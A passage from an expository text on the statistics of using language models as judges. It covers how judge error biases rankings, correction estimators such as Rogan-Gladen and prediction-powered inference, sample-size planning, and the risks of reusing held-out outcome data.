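A developer who only wants to know which system is best needs less information. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, worked out when unlimited scores from a judge would be enough to determine the true ranking. A simplex is the set of all ways to divide a total of 1 among several categories. With two possible scores it is a line segment, and with three a triangle. Each system is a point given by how often the judge awards it each score. Each true level of quality is also a point, given by how often the judge awards each score to answers at that level, and every system lies between these points.

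If a judge marks each reply as pass or fail, we can recover the ranking of systems from its pass rates when it has the same sensitivity and specificity for every system and passes good replies more often than bad ones, because the pass rate then rises steadily with the true success rate. The success rates themselves remain unknown, and adding more judges doesn't generally reveal them. Vossler and colleagues also allow for judges that treat their own answers differently. Recovering the ranking then requires at least two judges and four systems.

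The confident System B breaks the first condition, which is how it ranks above System A while solving fewer problems.

With three or more levels, even constant error rates are not enough. Suppose a judge scores 100 replies from each of two systems as 1 (useless), 2 (partly useful) or 3 (fully useful):

| | System D | System E |
|---|---|---|
| Replies scored 1 | 40 | 10 |
| Replies scored 2 | 30 | 80 |
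| Replies scored 3 | 30 | 10 |
| True average if the judge is always right | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| True average if it gives half of the fully useful replies a 2 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

In the last row, the judge gives the top score to only half of the replies that deserve it and makes no other mistakes. System D then has 60 fully useful replies and System E has 20, so System D is better. Either judge would produce the same scores, and each treats both systems alike, so scoring more replies could not show which system is better.

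A three-level ranking can still be useful. If the judge's scores for two systems are far enough apart, no plausible pattern of mistakes will reverse their order, and prior knowledge about the judge can narrow the range of plausible patterns. The proof uses each judge's scores separately and does not use information about which judges agreed on which replies, so it doesn't rule out the latent-class approach where conditional independence holds.

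Vossler and colleagues tested a ranking method that makes these assumptions explicit. On mathematics answers with three score levels, its 95 per cent intervals contained a system's true rank only 56 per cent of the time when error rates were assumed to be the same for every system. Allowing the rates to vary between systems raised this to 72 per cent, and the loosest setting raised it to 90 per cent. The ranks treated as true came from language-model judges given the correct solutions, so they may also contain errors.

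### Tests built from known changes

A developer can also change an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct verdict, then check whether the judge responds correctly. The simplest example is swapping the order of two answers. This doesn't change which answer is better, so if the judge's verdict changes, at least one of its two verdicts was wrong. In the position-bias study, Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on 18.9 per cent of pairs. Leaving ties aside, at least 9 per cent of its verdicts must therefore have been wrong.

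*LLM-FACETS* (2026) describes an evaluation tool that compares each pair of answers in both orders. Combining the two results can remove a preference for the first answer, but not a preference for longer answers, because changing the order doesn't change their lengths.

The support company could write two further sets of edits. The first would make replies friendlier, which should not change the verdict. The second would delete the one step that makes the fix work, which should change the verdict from "resolved" to "not resolved". If the judge passes a reply both before and after that deletion, it has missed a failure that the company caused deliberately.

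Chen and colleagues, who used both kinds of edit on scientific claims, call the two resulting rates a validity profile. The share of verdicts that changed when they should have, 31.9 per cent overall, varied considerably with the kind of edit:

| Edit that makes a claim go beyond its evidence | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier | 44.5% |
| Extending the claim to a neighbouring field | 44.5% |
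| Removing the conditions of the study | 37.9% |
| Turning one observation into a standing fact | 35.8% |
| Widening the population | 29.9% |
| Adding an intensifier | 23.5% |
| Deleting a hedge | 21.0% |

Edits that widened what a claim covered changed the verdict 38.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for edits that made it sound more certain. The gap was in the same direction for all seven judges, though close to zero for one. Llama 4 Scout kept its verdict on 97.9 per cent of the harmless edits but changed it on only 9.3 per cent of the others. The most responsive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, still missed 44 per cent of the changes. The grading scale may explain some of the misses, because a judge can detect a small change and still give the same grade.

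These tests depend on knowing what each edit changes. When Chen and colleagues asked a language model to pad sentences without changing their meaning, it added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. In a first batch of 46, annotators found that about two thirds of the edits changed how much the sentence claimed. A filter for such phrases cut this to about a tenth. Even then, the annotators could not agree on whether adding detail changes the claim, and the researchers dropped both kinds of lengthening edit from the results. The support company would likewise need a technician to confirm that a deleted step was essential.

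A judge that fails one of these tests does not measure what it should, at least on inputs like those in the test. Passing is evidence that it does, but only for the changes tested. A judge that handles every swap correctly may still prefer a cheerful tone or its own model's answers, both of which *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists among known biases. Editing the text also cannot reveal a failure that lies outside it, such as a software update that stops a recommended fix from working.

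### Voting, vetoes and human labels on one task

Voting rules and human labels can be compared directly when the same outputs have both. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then had all 14 judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found between 86.5 and 95.4 per cent of it valid. The judges typically recognized more than 96 per cent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback.

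The study compared several ways of estimating the share of a model's feedback that is valid:

| Method | Use of human labels | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single judge | None | 17.6 |
| Majority of 14 judges | None | 14.8 |
| Majority, after repairing missing verdicts | None | 4.8 |
| Veto by any four judges, after repair | To choose the number four | 2.8 |
| Statistical correction, no labels | None | 15.8 |
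| Statistical correction, five labelled models | To estimate the judges' error rates | 1.2 |

Most of the improvement from 14.8 to 2.8 came from repairing the data. Nearly 10 per cent of the verdicts were missing or unreadable, and the majority rule counted feedback as invalid unless eight judges passed it. After the researchers recovered most of those verdicts, the veto's advantage over the majority was two points.

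The veto was also accurate largely because of the models it was tested on. It rejected 4.5 per cent of the valid feedback and passed 69 per cent of the invalid feedback. These errors cancel out when about 94 per cent of the feedback is valid, and five of the six models had rates within two points of that. With the same error rates, the veto would give a score of 88 per cent to a model whose feedback was valid only 70 per cent of the time. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback received passes from all 14 judges, and no voting rule can separate it from valid feedback that also received 14 passes.

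The statistical correction uses the identity that links a pass rate to the true rate, sensitivity and specificity. Pass rates alone cannot determine the true rates, even though 14 models and 14 judges give 196 pass rates and only 42 unknowns. Each judge's pass rate is a linear function of the true rate, so raising or stretching all the true rates together, and adjusting the judges' error rates to match, leaves every pass rate the same. This is the two-level case of the simplex result, in which success rates stay unknown however many judges there are, and it helps explain the error of 15.8 points without labels.

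With labels for one model's feedback, the correction matched the best voting rule, and with labels for five, its error fell to 1.2 points. That last figure isn't quite comparable with the others, because it averages the errors on one left-out model at a time, while the voting figures are the largest error among six models. The correction's advantage doesn't depend on this difference, since Jain and colleagues report that with four or more labelled models, it beat the best voting rule even with the least favourable choice of models to label.

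The labels for five of the six models took about 200 hours of work. The correction also assumes that a judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model it scores, which Jain and colleagues call a strong assumption. It held well enough for these six models, which did similar work at similar levels of quality. For a system like the confident System B, the company would need labels on that system's own replies.

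## Estimating the evaluator's error from outputs with known outcomes

The support company can measure its judge's error by learning what happened to some of the customers. Suppose it collects 10,400 of System A's replies, runs the judge on all of them, and picks 400 at random. A week later it calls those 400 customers and asks whether the problem is gone. If everyone answers correctly, the company has a paired sample of 400 replies with both a score and an outcome, and another 10,000 replies with only a score.

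### What the pairs add

The 10,000 scores supply one number, a pass rate of 0.66. The paired sample shows how scores and outcomes occur together. One possible result, in which the company happened to pick slightly more failures than usual, is:

| | Judge: "resolved" | Judge: "not resolved" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solved a week later | 206 | 22 | 228 |
| Problem not solved | 50 | 122 | 172 |
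| Total | 256 | 144 | 400 |

From these counts the company can estimate the judge's sensitivity (206/228, or 0.90), its specificity (122/172, or 0.71) and the share of problems solved (228/400, or 0.57). It can also tell which of the three worlds it is in, although all three produced identical scores. A sample of 400 would contain about 48 wrongly passed replies in World 1, 120 in World 2 and 8 in World 3, so the 50 found here fit only World 1.

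Developers often reduce such a table to the share of outputs on which the judge and the outcome agree, here 328 out of 400, or 82 per cent. That figure only loosely limits the judge's bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that an agreement of *r* permits a bias of up to 1 − *r* in either direction, as long as the system produces enough good and bad outputs for all the mistakes to be of one kind. A judge that mislabels 18 per cent of replies overstates the success rate by 18 percentage points if all its mistakes are wrongful passes, and understates it by 18 if all are wrongful failures. For System A, the two kinds of mistake mostly cancel, leaving a bias of six points.

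With 82 per cent agreement on every system, a developer could therefore be sure which of two systems had the higher true rate only if the rates differed by more than 36 points. Leading models often differ by only one or two points, and being sure of their order would require agreement above 99 per cent.

An evaluator's errors can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a developer uses its answers as the key for marking two better models. Both get the same 80 right. The first also gets 5 of the remaining 20 right, and the second gets 15. Each of these extra correct answers loses a mark because the key is wrong on those questions. The first model therefore scores 95 with 85 correct answers, and the second scores 85 with 95 correct answers.

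Real errors are less regular, but Dorner and colleagues found a similar effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Llama 3 70B answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly, but using its answers as the answer key badly distorted the ranking of the ten leading models. An artificial judge that was right only 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random, left the ranking almost unchanged. It made more errors, but they did not favour any model.

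### Three corrections

The oldest correction comes from epidemiology, where W. J. Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It rearranges the identity that gave System A's pass rate:

true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / *J*, where *J* = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

*J*, known as Youden's index, is the judge's pass rate on good replies minus its pass rate on bad ones. The correction gives (0.66 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60 = 0.60 with the exact error rates and 0.603 with the estimates from the sample above.

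The company has to estimate both error rates, and their uncertainty carries over to the result. Write *t* for the true rate, *Se* and *Sp* for sensitivity and specificity, *N* for the number of replies with scores only, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ for the numbers of good and bad replies in the paired sample. Lee and colleagues, who recommend this correction, give its approximate variance as

[*V*(score)/*N* + (1 − *t*)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*n*₀ + *t*² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*n*₁] / *J*².

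For System A, with 240 good and 160 bad replies expected in the sample, the standard error is 0.032. Because of the division by *J*², the estimate is almost useless when the judge is close to guessing and *J* is near zero.

The difference estimator skips the error rates. It measures the judge's average error on the paired sample and subtracts it from the pass rate on the other replies:

estimate = pass rate − (sample pass rate − sample share solved).

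In the example, the corrected estimate is 0.66 − (0.64 − 0.57) = 0.59. Statisticians now call this method prediction-powered inference. The estimate's variance is *V*(score)/*N* + *V*(score − outcome)/*n*, where *n* is the size of the paired sample. The judge mislabels 18 per cent of System A's replies and has a bias of 0.06, so *V*(score − outcome) is 0.18 − 0.06² = 0.1764, and the estimate's standard error is 0.0215.

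A tuned version gives the judge's information only as much weight as it deserves. It starts from the share solved in the sample and adjusts for how the sample's scores differ from the rest:

estimate = sample share solved + *w* × (pass rate − sample pass rate).

The judge passed 64 per cent of the sampled replies and 66 per cent of the others, which suggests that the sampled replies were slightly worse than the rest. Among replies that the judge passes, 82 per cent solve the problem, compared with 18 per cent of those it fails, a difference of 64 percentage points. Two extra percentage points of passes should therefore mean about 2 × 0.64 = 1.3 extra points of solved problems. The best multiplier is slightly lower, at 0.62, because the other 10,000 scores are also only a sample. The adjusted estimate is 0.57 + 0.62 × 0.02, or about 0.58.

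All three corrections turn out to have this form when the paired sample is drawn from the system being evaluated. The difference estimator sets *w* to 1. Rogan and Gladen's sets it to 1/*J*, which is 1.67 here, as Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows algebraically. Ignoring the judge altogether sets it to zero. For any fixed weight, the variance is

*V*(outcome)/*n* + *w*² *V*(score)(1/*n* + 1/*N*) − 2*w* *C*/*n*,

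where *C* is the covariance of score and outcome. System A has *V*(outcome) = 0.24, *V*(score) = 0.2244 and *C* = 0.144. The last column below converts each standard error into the number of outcomes that would be equally precise without a judge.

| Estimate from 10,000 scores and 400 outcomes | Weight *w* | Standard error | 95% interval | Worth this many outcomes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes alone | 0 | 0.0245 | ±0.048 | 400 |
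| Tuned | 0.62 | 0.019 | ±0.038 | 635 |
| Difference | 1 | 0.0215 | ±0.042 | 518 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 0.032 | ±0.063 | 235 |

The raw pass rate has a standard error of only 0.005, but on average it is six percentage points too high. Even the least precise estimate in the table has a smaller typical error than the raw pass rate.

The variance is a parabola in *w* with its minimum below 1, and 1/*J* is above 1 for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, so the order of the last three rows is not specific to System A. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for pass-or-fail scores no method can be more precise in large samples than the tuned estimator, and that Rogan and Gladen's estimator is less precise than the difference estimator. When they simulated a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen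 intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

These results assume that the company chose the 400 replies at random from the same stream as the other 10,000. The judge's error rates and average error then differ between the two groups only by chance, so each correction is at least approximately unbiased.

Collecting 100,000 scores instead of 10,000 lowers the tuned estimator's standard error only from 0.0194 to 0.0192, and an unlimited number would leave it at 0.0192. Following up 800 customers instead of 400 would reduce it to 0.0139.

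### How many outcomes to collect

When scores are plentiful, the number of outcomes that the tuned estimator needs is approximately

*t*(1 − *t*)(1 − *r*²) / (standard error)²,

where *r* is the correlation between score and outcome. For System A *r* is 0.62 and *r*² is 0.385, so the judge saves about 38 per cent of the calls at any level of precision:

| 95% interval wanted | Outcomes alone | Tuned, unlimited scores |
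|---|---|---|
| ±0.05 | 370 | 230 |
| ±0.03 | 1,020 | 630 |
| ±0.02 | 2,300 | 1,420 |
| ±0.01 | 9,220 | 5,670 |

The company would need a small pilot to estimate *r*. In the simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), adding a judge became worthwhile at an *r*² of about 0.4, where each human label was about as informative as 1.5 labels without the judge. The *r*² for System A's judge is just below that. A company with cheap follow-up calls might reasonably drop the judge and make more calls instead.

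Repeating the judge's ratings would help modestly here. Averaging four ratings from the company's second judge raises their correlation with the outcome from 0.46 to 0.55. Each known outcome would then be worth at most 1.43 outcomes used without the ratings, up from 1.27. The estimate of the judge's error would still come from the known outcomes.

Dividing the calls unevenly between types of output can also reduce the number needed. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) uses a two-stage survey design, in which the judge scores every output and humans rate a random subsample, and derives the sample sizes needed for a chosen statistical power. It recommends more human ratings for the types of output on which the judge predicts poorly. Suppose half of the company's customers have password problems and half have hardware faults, and the variance in outcomes that the judge leaves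 unexplained is 0.04 for passwords and 0.23 for hardware. If judge scores are plentiful, splitting 400 calls equally gives a standard error of 0.0184, while making about 118 password calls and 282 hardware calls reduces it to 0.0170. The company must then weight each group by its share of customers, or hardware faults will count too heavily in the average.

Lee and colleagues plan samples for the Rogan–Gladen correction using a judge that happens to have the same error rates as the company's. They say that with a pass rate of 0.30 and unlimited scores, about 200 labelled examples, split equally between good and bad outputs, give a 95 per cent interval shorter than 0.1. That seems optimistic, since the formula in their published code gives about 0.13. The case is also easy, because this judge passes 30 per cent of bad replies. A pass rate of 0.30 therefore implies a true rate of zero, and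 half the interval is cut off because a rate can't be negative. An interval of that length for System A would need about 560 outcomes.

They also propose using a pilot of about ten good and ten bad examples to choose the mix for the full sample. When sensitivity and specificity are high, the best ratio of bad to good examples is approximately (1/pass rate − 1) × √[(1 − *Sp*)/(1 − *Se*)]. For System A, this gives about 189 bad and 211 good replies out of 400, which lowers the standard error only from 0.032 to 0.031. The company could not easily choose this mix, because it does not know which replies worked until it has called the customers. The method suits developers who already have a stock of labelled outputs.

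### A limit on the savings

With the tuned estimator, each outcome is worth at most 1/(1 − *r*²) outcomes without a judge, however many scores a developer collects. This limit is 1.63 for System A, so 400 outcomes give at most the precision of about 650 without a judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that for pass-or-fail scores no other unbiased estimator can do better, unless it also uses information about the individual prompts.

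They then consider a judge whose agreement with the true verdicts is at least 50 per cent but no higher than the evaluated model's success rate. In that case *r*² is at most one half, so the judge can save at most half of the labels.

To see why, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and a judge marks ten of the 100 incorrectly. At best, the judge rejects all ten wrong answers along with ten right ones. Half of the answers it rejects are then correct, so a rejection is weak evidence of an error. Here *r*² is 0.44, and each label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. As the model and judge both approach perfection, the value of a label approaches two but never exceeds it.

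The limit does not apply here, because the judge agrees with 82 per cent of System A's outcomes, which is higher than System A's 60 per cent success rate. It would apply to an assistant that solved 90 per cent of problems, because a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would agree with only 88 per cent of that assistant's outcomes. Each known outcome would then be worth only 1.32 outcomes used without the judge, so the judge would save less labelling on the better assistant despite agreeing with its outcomes more often.

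Dorner and colleagues calculated the limit for real models. On MMLU, with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges, each label was worth less than two except when the stronger judges judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the value of a label came close to two for some models but did not reach it. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, each label was worth less than two even when the strongest model tested judged the weakest.

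Letting the judge report a probability instead of a verdict always helped, but did not raise the figure above two for a model stronger than the judge. Splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects changed little. The figure exceeded two in six subjects when Claude judged GPT-4, and in one subject when Llama 3.1 405B judged GPT-4.

All of these models are now old, but the proof does not depend on which models are used. It does assume random sampling, and the limit of two also assumes that judging is about as hard as the task. Checking a mathematical proof or running a program can be much easier than writing one, and a developer with enough examples can train a specialized evaluator. In either case the judge may be far more accurate than the system, which can make the savings larger. Support replies are less promising because the judge has to predict what will happen on a machine it has no access to.

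### Tests on human preferences

Two groups tested the corrections on votes from Chatbot Arena. The quantity to estimate is the share of votes a model wins, and a developer can hide most of the votes and check the estimates against them.

Chen, Lu and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using 414 to 494 votes for each comparison. They revealed a random tenth of the votes to the estimators and repeated the split 1,000 times. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, scored every pair of answers. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the raw judge's 90 per cent interval never contained the true rate. The tuned intervals contained it about as often as they should. They were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.35 to 0.44 for the difference estimator and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan and Gladen's.

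An interval nearly as wide as the whole scale is uninformative, and the tuned intervals are also unimpressive. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 revealed votes alone would give intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the judges seem to have added no precision. This is unsurprising because *J* was between 0.14 and 0.46.

Lee and colleagues estimated the win rates of six older models in a similar way, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The raw win rates were biased for all six, and the Rogan–Gladen correction brought the average bias close to zero. Its 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate in 95 to 99 per cent of 100 random splits, with average lengths between 0.18 and 0.27. They also checked how often each method put all six models in the right order:

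| Judge | Share of votes revealed | Correct order, raw scores | Correct order, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw scores already put the six models in nearly the right order, and with few labels, the correction added more error through noise than it removed by reducing bias. Two of the models had true win rates only about six points apart, so estimates with intervals this wide would often reverse them. With more labels, the correction helped. The raw scores did worse in the last row because revealing more votes left fewer for testing.

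Lee and colleagues also worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction is more precise than the human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, and even at 0.90 the correction is more precise only when the true rate is between 0.17 and 0.83. They checked seven judges against these conditions, using Chatbot Arena votes on one of the six models. None met the conditions, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini did meet them on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

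The correction also works for graded scores, but it needs an error rate for every combination of true and assigned grade. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that avoided extreme grades when sorting 1,000 papers into six categories. The judge put about 312 papers in "weak accept" when the true number was 250, and a correction based on 200 labelled papers lowered the estimate to about 265. With rare categories or many grades, a sample of that size would contain too few examples of each.

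### Borrowing error rates from another system

The confident System B solves 55 per cent of problems, but its pass rate is 0.72, and the judge's specificity on its outputs is only 0.50. The company has already called 400 of System A's customers and might hope to reuse the error rates it found when it evaluates System B. Of the corrections described here, only Rogan and Gladen's is suited to such reuse, because it treats sensitivity and specificity as properties of the judge.

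The corrected figure for System B is then (0.72 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60 = 0.70, which is 15 points too high, while System A's is 0.60. The correction widens System B's false lead from six points in the raw scores to ten. With 10,000 scores from each system, the 95 per cent interval for that lead runs from about 7.5 to 12.5 points, even though System B is actually five points worse than System A.

Fiedler gives a formula for the bias that comes from borrowed error rates:

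bias = [*t* × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − *t*) × (difference in specificity)] / *J*.

Each difference is the evaluated system's rate minus the borrowed rate, *t* is the evaluated system's true rate, and *J* is the value for the system whose rates were borrowed. For System B, the formula gives (0 + 0.45 × 0.20)/0.60 = 0.15. Dividing by *J* correctly undoes the judge's compression of real differences, but it also enlarges false ones. The tuned estimator has the same problem, because to be unbiased with another system's outcomes it must use a weight of 1/*J*, which makes it the Rogan–Gladen correction.

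Fiedler tested borrowed error rates on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice benchmark than MMLU. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. A judge read their reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct choice. The answer key supplied the true result. A third of the questions served as the paired sample and the rest as the test. For the shared correction, Fiedler estimated the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models, as a developer might when comparing a new model with an existing one.

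Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points with 95 per cent intervals, came out as follows when Mistral Large was the judge:

| Method | Mathematics (true lead +0.3) | Biology (true lead +4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own rates, twice the labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
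| Tuned, each model's own labels, same total | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| Tuned, each model's own labels, twice the total | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

In biology, the shared correction turned a real lead of about five points into a deficit of 33, with an interval far from zero. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, it produced a smaller false deficit of 22 points. Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09, close to guessing, for Gemma's.

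The tuned estimates correctly put Gemma ahead of Qwen in biology but exaggerated its lead. Some of this error may come from how the questions happened to be divided. The estimator is approximately unbiased over many random divisions, and Fiedler used only one. Both judges' tuned estimates were about four points too high for Gemma and about five points too low for Qwen, as would happen if the paired questions suited Gemma unusually well. The agreement between the judges is therefore not independent evidence of a flaw in the method.

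Fiedler recommends estimating *J* separately for each system, with an interval for the difference, before using shared error rates. That check would have given a clear warning in biology. But it would have missed the problem in mathematics, where the intervals for the difference included zero and the shared correction still gave Qwen a false lead. A developer who can't detect a difference in error rates may have too few labels, and when two systems are nearly tied, a small undetected difference is enough to put the wrong one ahead.

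Raw scores can also happen to give the right difference between two models when both scores are wrong. On law questions, Mistral Large's judgments put Gemma's accuracy at 72.3 per cent and Qwen's at 69.8, a lead of 2.5 points. Their true accuracies were 33.4 and 30.8 per cent, a lead of 2.6 points. The judge overstated both accuracies by about 39 points, and a developer who checked only the difference would have missed the error.

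With 400 outcomes from System B's own customers and 10,000 scores, the tuned estimate centres on 0.55 with a standard error of 0.022. The plain difference estimator would be slightly worse than ignoring the judge here, because so many of System B's passes are wrong. With the tuned estimate, System A's estimated lead would centre on five points, with an interval from about −1 to +11. This removes the false lead for System B, but 800 calls would often be too few to establish that System A is better. To have an 80 per cent chance of establishing that at the usual significance level, we would need about 1,090 outcomes from each system with unlimited scores, or 1,530 without a judge.

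Benchmark developers can often compare two systems more precisely by giving both the same questions and analysing the differences question by question, which removes some of the variation between questions. The company can't do this because a customer normally gets a reply from only one assistant.

### When the paired sample is out of date

Companies also reuse paired samples over time, since scores arrive every day and outcomes are expensive to collect. Lee and colleagues compared the corrections when the share of good outputs differs between the paired sample and the new outputs, but the judge's error rates on good and bad outputs stay the same. In that case, the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid, while the difference estimator and the estimate from the paired outcomes alone become biased.

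Suppose the company had collected its paired sample when System A solved 40 per cent of problems, and the judge had the same sensitivity and specificity as now. The judge's pass rate would have been 0.54, an overstatement of 14 percentage points instead of today's six. Subtracting 14 points from the current 0.66 gives 0.52, which is eight points too low. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives the correct value of 0.60 because the judge's error rates have not changed.

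The opposite can happen too. Suppose System A solved 60 per cent of problems both then and now, but has since adopted a more confident style that lowers the judge's specificity from 0.70 to 0.50. Its pass rate rises to 0.74. The old outcomes are still right, and the Rogan–Gladen correction has the largest error of all:

| Estimate of a true rate of 0.60 | Success rate has changed, error rates have not | Specificity has changed, success rate has not |
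|---|---|---|
| Old outcomes alone | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Tuned | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Difference | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.60 | 0.73 |

The choice of correction therefore depends on which change is more likely. Lee and colleagues argue that a fixed judge with a fixed prompt should keep its error rates. This is plausible when the same system gets harder or easier questions of the same kind, but less plausible after a redesign, and Fiedler's results show that the assumption can fail badly between models. If the company had a new random sample from the current system, it would not have to choose, and the tuned estimator would be the most precise.

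Sensitivity and specificity can also change when neither the judge nor the assistant does, because each is an average over different kinds of reply. Suppose the judge's specificity is 0.90 for password problems and 0.50 for hardware faults. If the unsuccessful replies are evenly divided between the two, its overall specificity is 0.70. If a faulty batch of printers raised the hardware share of unsuccessful replies to three quarters, overall specificity would fall to 0.60, even though the judge's specificity for each kind of problem had not changed.

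Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's estimate, and combining the results. This protects against changes in the mix of groups, but each group needs its own known outcomes. If 400 calls were divided evenly among four groups, each group would have 100, and perhaps 40 of those would be failures that could be used to estimate specificity. The company would also have to know in advance which differences between replies affect the judge.

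## When a held-out outcome check can be trusted

Every correction in the previous section relied on follow-up calls to 400 customers. Those corrections would be unreliable if the company's engineers had already used the outcomes to tune the judge, if the customers were not a random sample, or if the judge or the assistant had since changed. They would also be unreliable if customers' reports did not reliably show whether their problems were solved.

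### Outcomes that nobody has used

Suppose the engineers try 50 wordings of the judge's prompt, compare each one's verdicts with the 400 outcomes, and keep the wording that agrees best. If every wording really agrees with 82 per cent of outcomes and their mistakes are unrelated, the best will appear to agree with about 86 per cent. Real wordings share many mistakes, so the inflation would be smaller. The engineers can avoid this inflation by choosing the wording on 200 of the outcomes and measuring its agreement on the other 200.

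Choosing systems by their outcomes has the same effect. If 20 versions of the assistant each solve 60 per cent of problems and the company follows up 100 customers per version, the version with the best result will appear to solve about 69 per cent. A fresh sample of 100 of its customers would give an estimate of about 60 per cent. Repeating the check corrects the error because the customers' reports, unlike the judge's verdicts, are not biased towards any version.

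A held-out set also becomes less reliable when people keep consulting it. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes machine-learning competitions in which teams submit a model, see its score on hidden data, adjust the model and submit again. Their public scores can keep improving while true performance does not. Hardt warns that a company's internal benchmark can become unreliable in the same way.

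This can happen even if the analyst never sees an individual outcome. Suppose she writes 100 rules that each label replies "solved" or "not solved" by coin toss. She learns only whether each rule agrees with more or fewer than half of the 400 held-out outcomes, reverses the rules that do worse, and takes a majority vote of all 100. The majority will agree with roughly 65 per cent of the held-out outcomes, but with only 50 per cent of new ones. The best single rule would have reached about 56 per cent, so the usual statistical correction for testing 100 rules would not account for the majority's 65 per cent.

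Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain that such allowances work when the analyst fixes the list of rules without consulting the held-out data. They fail when earlier answers guide later questions. The paper proposes an algorithm called Thresholdout, which limits how much each answer reveals:

1. The analyst works freely with a training set but can reach the held-out set only through the algorithm.
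2. She asks for an average, such as the share of replies that a new version of the judge labels correctly.
3. The algorithm calculates that average on both sets. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as one percentage point, it returns the training average, and she learns only that the two are close.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average with some random noise added, and reduces a fixed budget by one.
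5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, so the analyst can't work out the held-out average by testing where the answers change.

Hardt says that the number of permitted uses grows roughly as the square of the held-out set's size. In the theorem, the square limits only how often the training set misleads the analyst, and the total number of questions can grow exponentially. *The Generic Holdout* estimates that under ordinary, unprotected reuse, the number of questions the set can support grows only in proportion to its size.

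Those are rates of growth, and the constants in the proof are large. To be 95 per cent sure that 100 answers were all within five percentage points of the truth, the company would need about 5.5 million held-out outcomes by the published formula, even with the smallest possible budget. Proofs of this kind allow for the worst case, so the algorithm may work well with far fewer, but a company with 400 outcomes can't rely on the guarantee. It would do better to call new customers before each important decision and to record how often anyone has consulted the old outcomes.

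### A random sample of the outputs being judged

Suppose the company sends every ticket that the judge marks "not resolved" to a human agent. Nobody then learns whether System A's reply would have worked on its own, so the company can follow up only the replies marked "resolved". It calls 200 of those customers and finds that 164 problems, or 82 per cent, were solved. That result fits all of these possibilities, shown for 1,000 replies:

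| | No wrongful rejections | System A | Many wrongful rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes, problem solved | 540 | 540 | 540 |
| Judge passes, problem not solved | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Judge fails, problem solved | 0 | 60 | 200 |
| Judge fails, problem not solved | 340 | 280 | 140 |
| True success rate | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Sensitivity | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The judge passed every successful reply in the follow-up sample, so its sensitivity appears perfect. If the company assumed that all the rejected replies had failed, it would put System A's success rate at 54 per cent and conclude that the judge overstates it by 12 points instead of six. More calls to the same group would not correct this error.

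The company could instead leave a random 40 of the 340 rejected tickets with System A for a week. It would expect to find about seven solved problems. Weighting each group's solved rate by its share of all replies gives 0.66 × 0.82 + 0.34 × 7/40, or about 60 per cent. Pooling the 240 calls would give 71 per cent, because passed replies make up a larger share of the calls than of all replies.

Uneven sampling is acceptable if the company knows each reply's chance of selection. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) adjust for it in *Causal Judge Evaluation* by dividing each labelled output's correction by that output's chance of selection. This adjustment cannot account for rejected replies if their chance of selection is zero.

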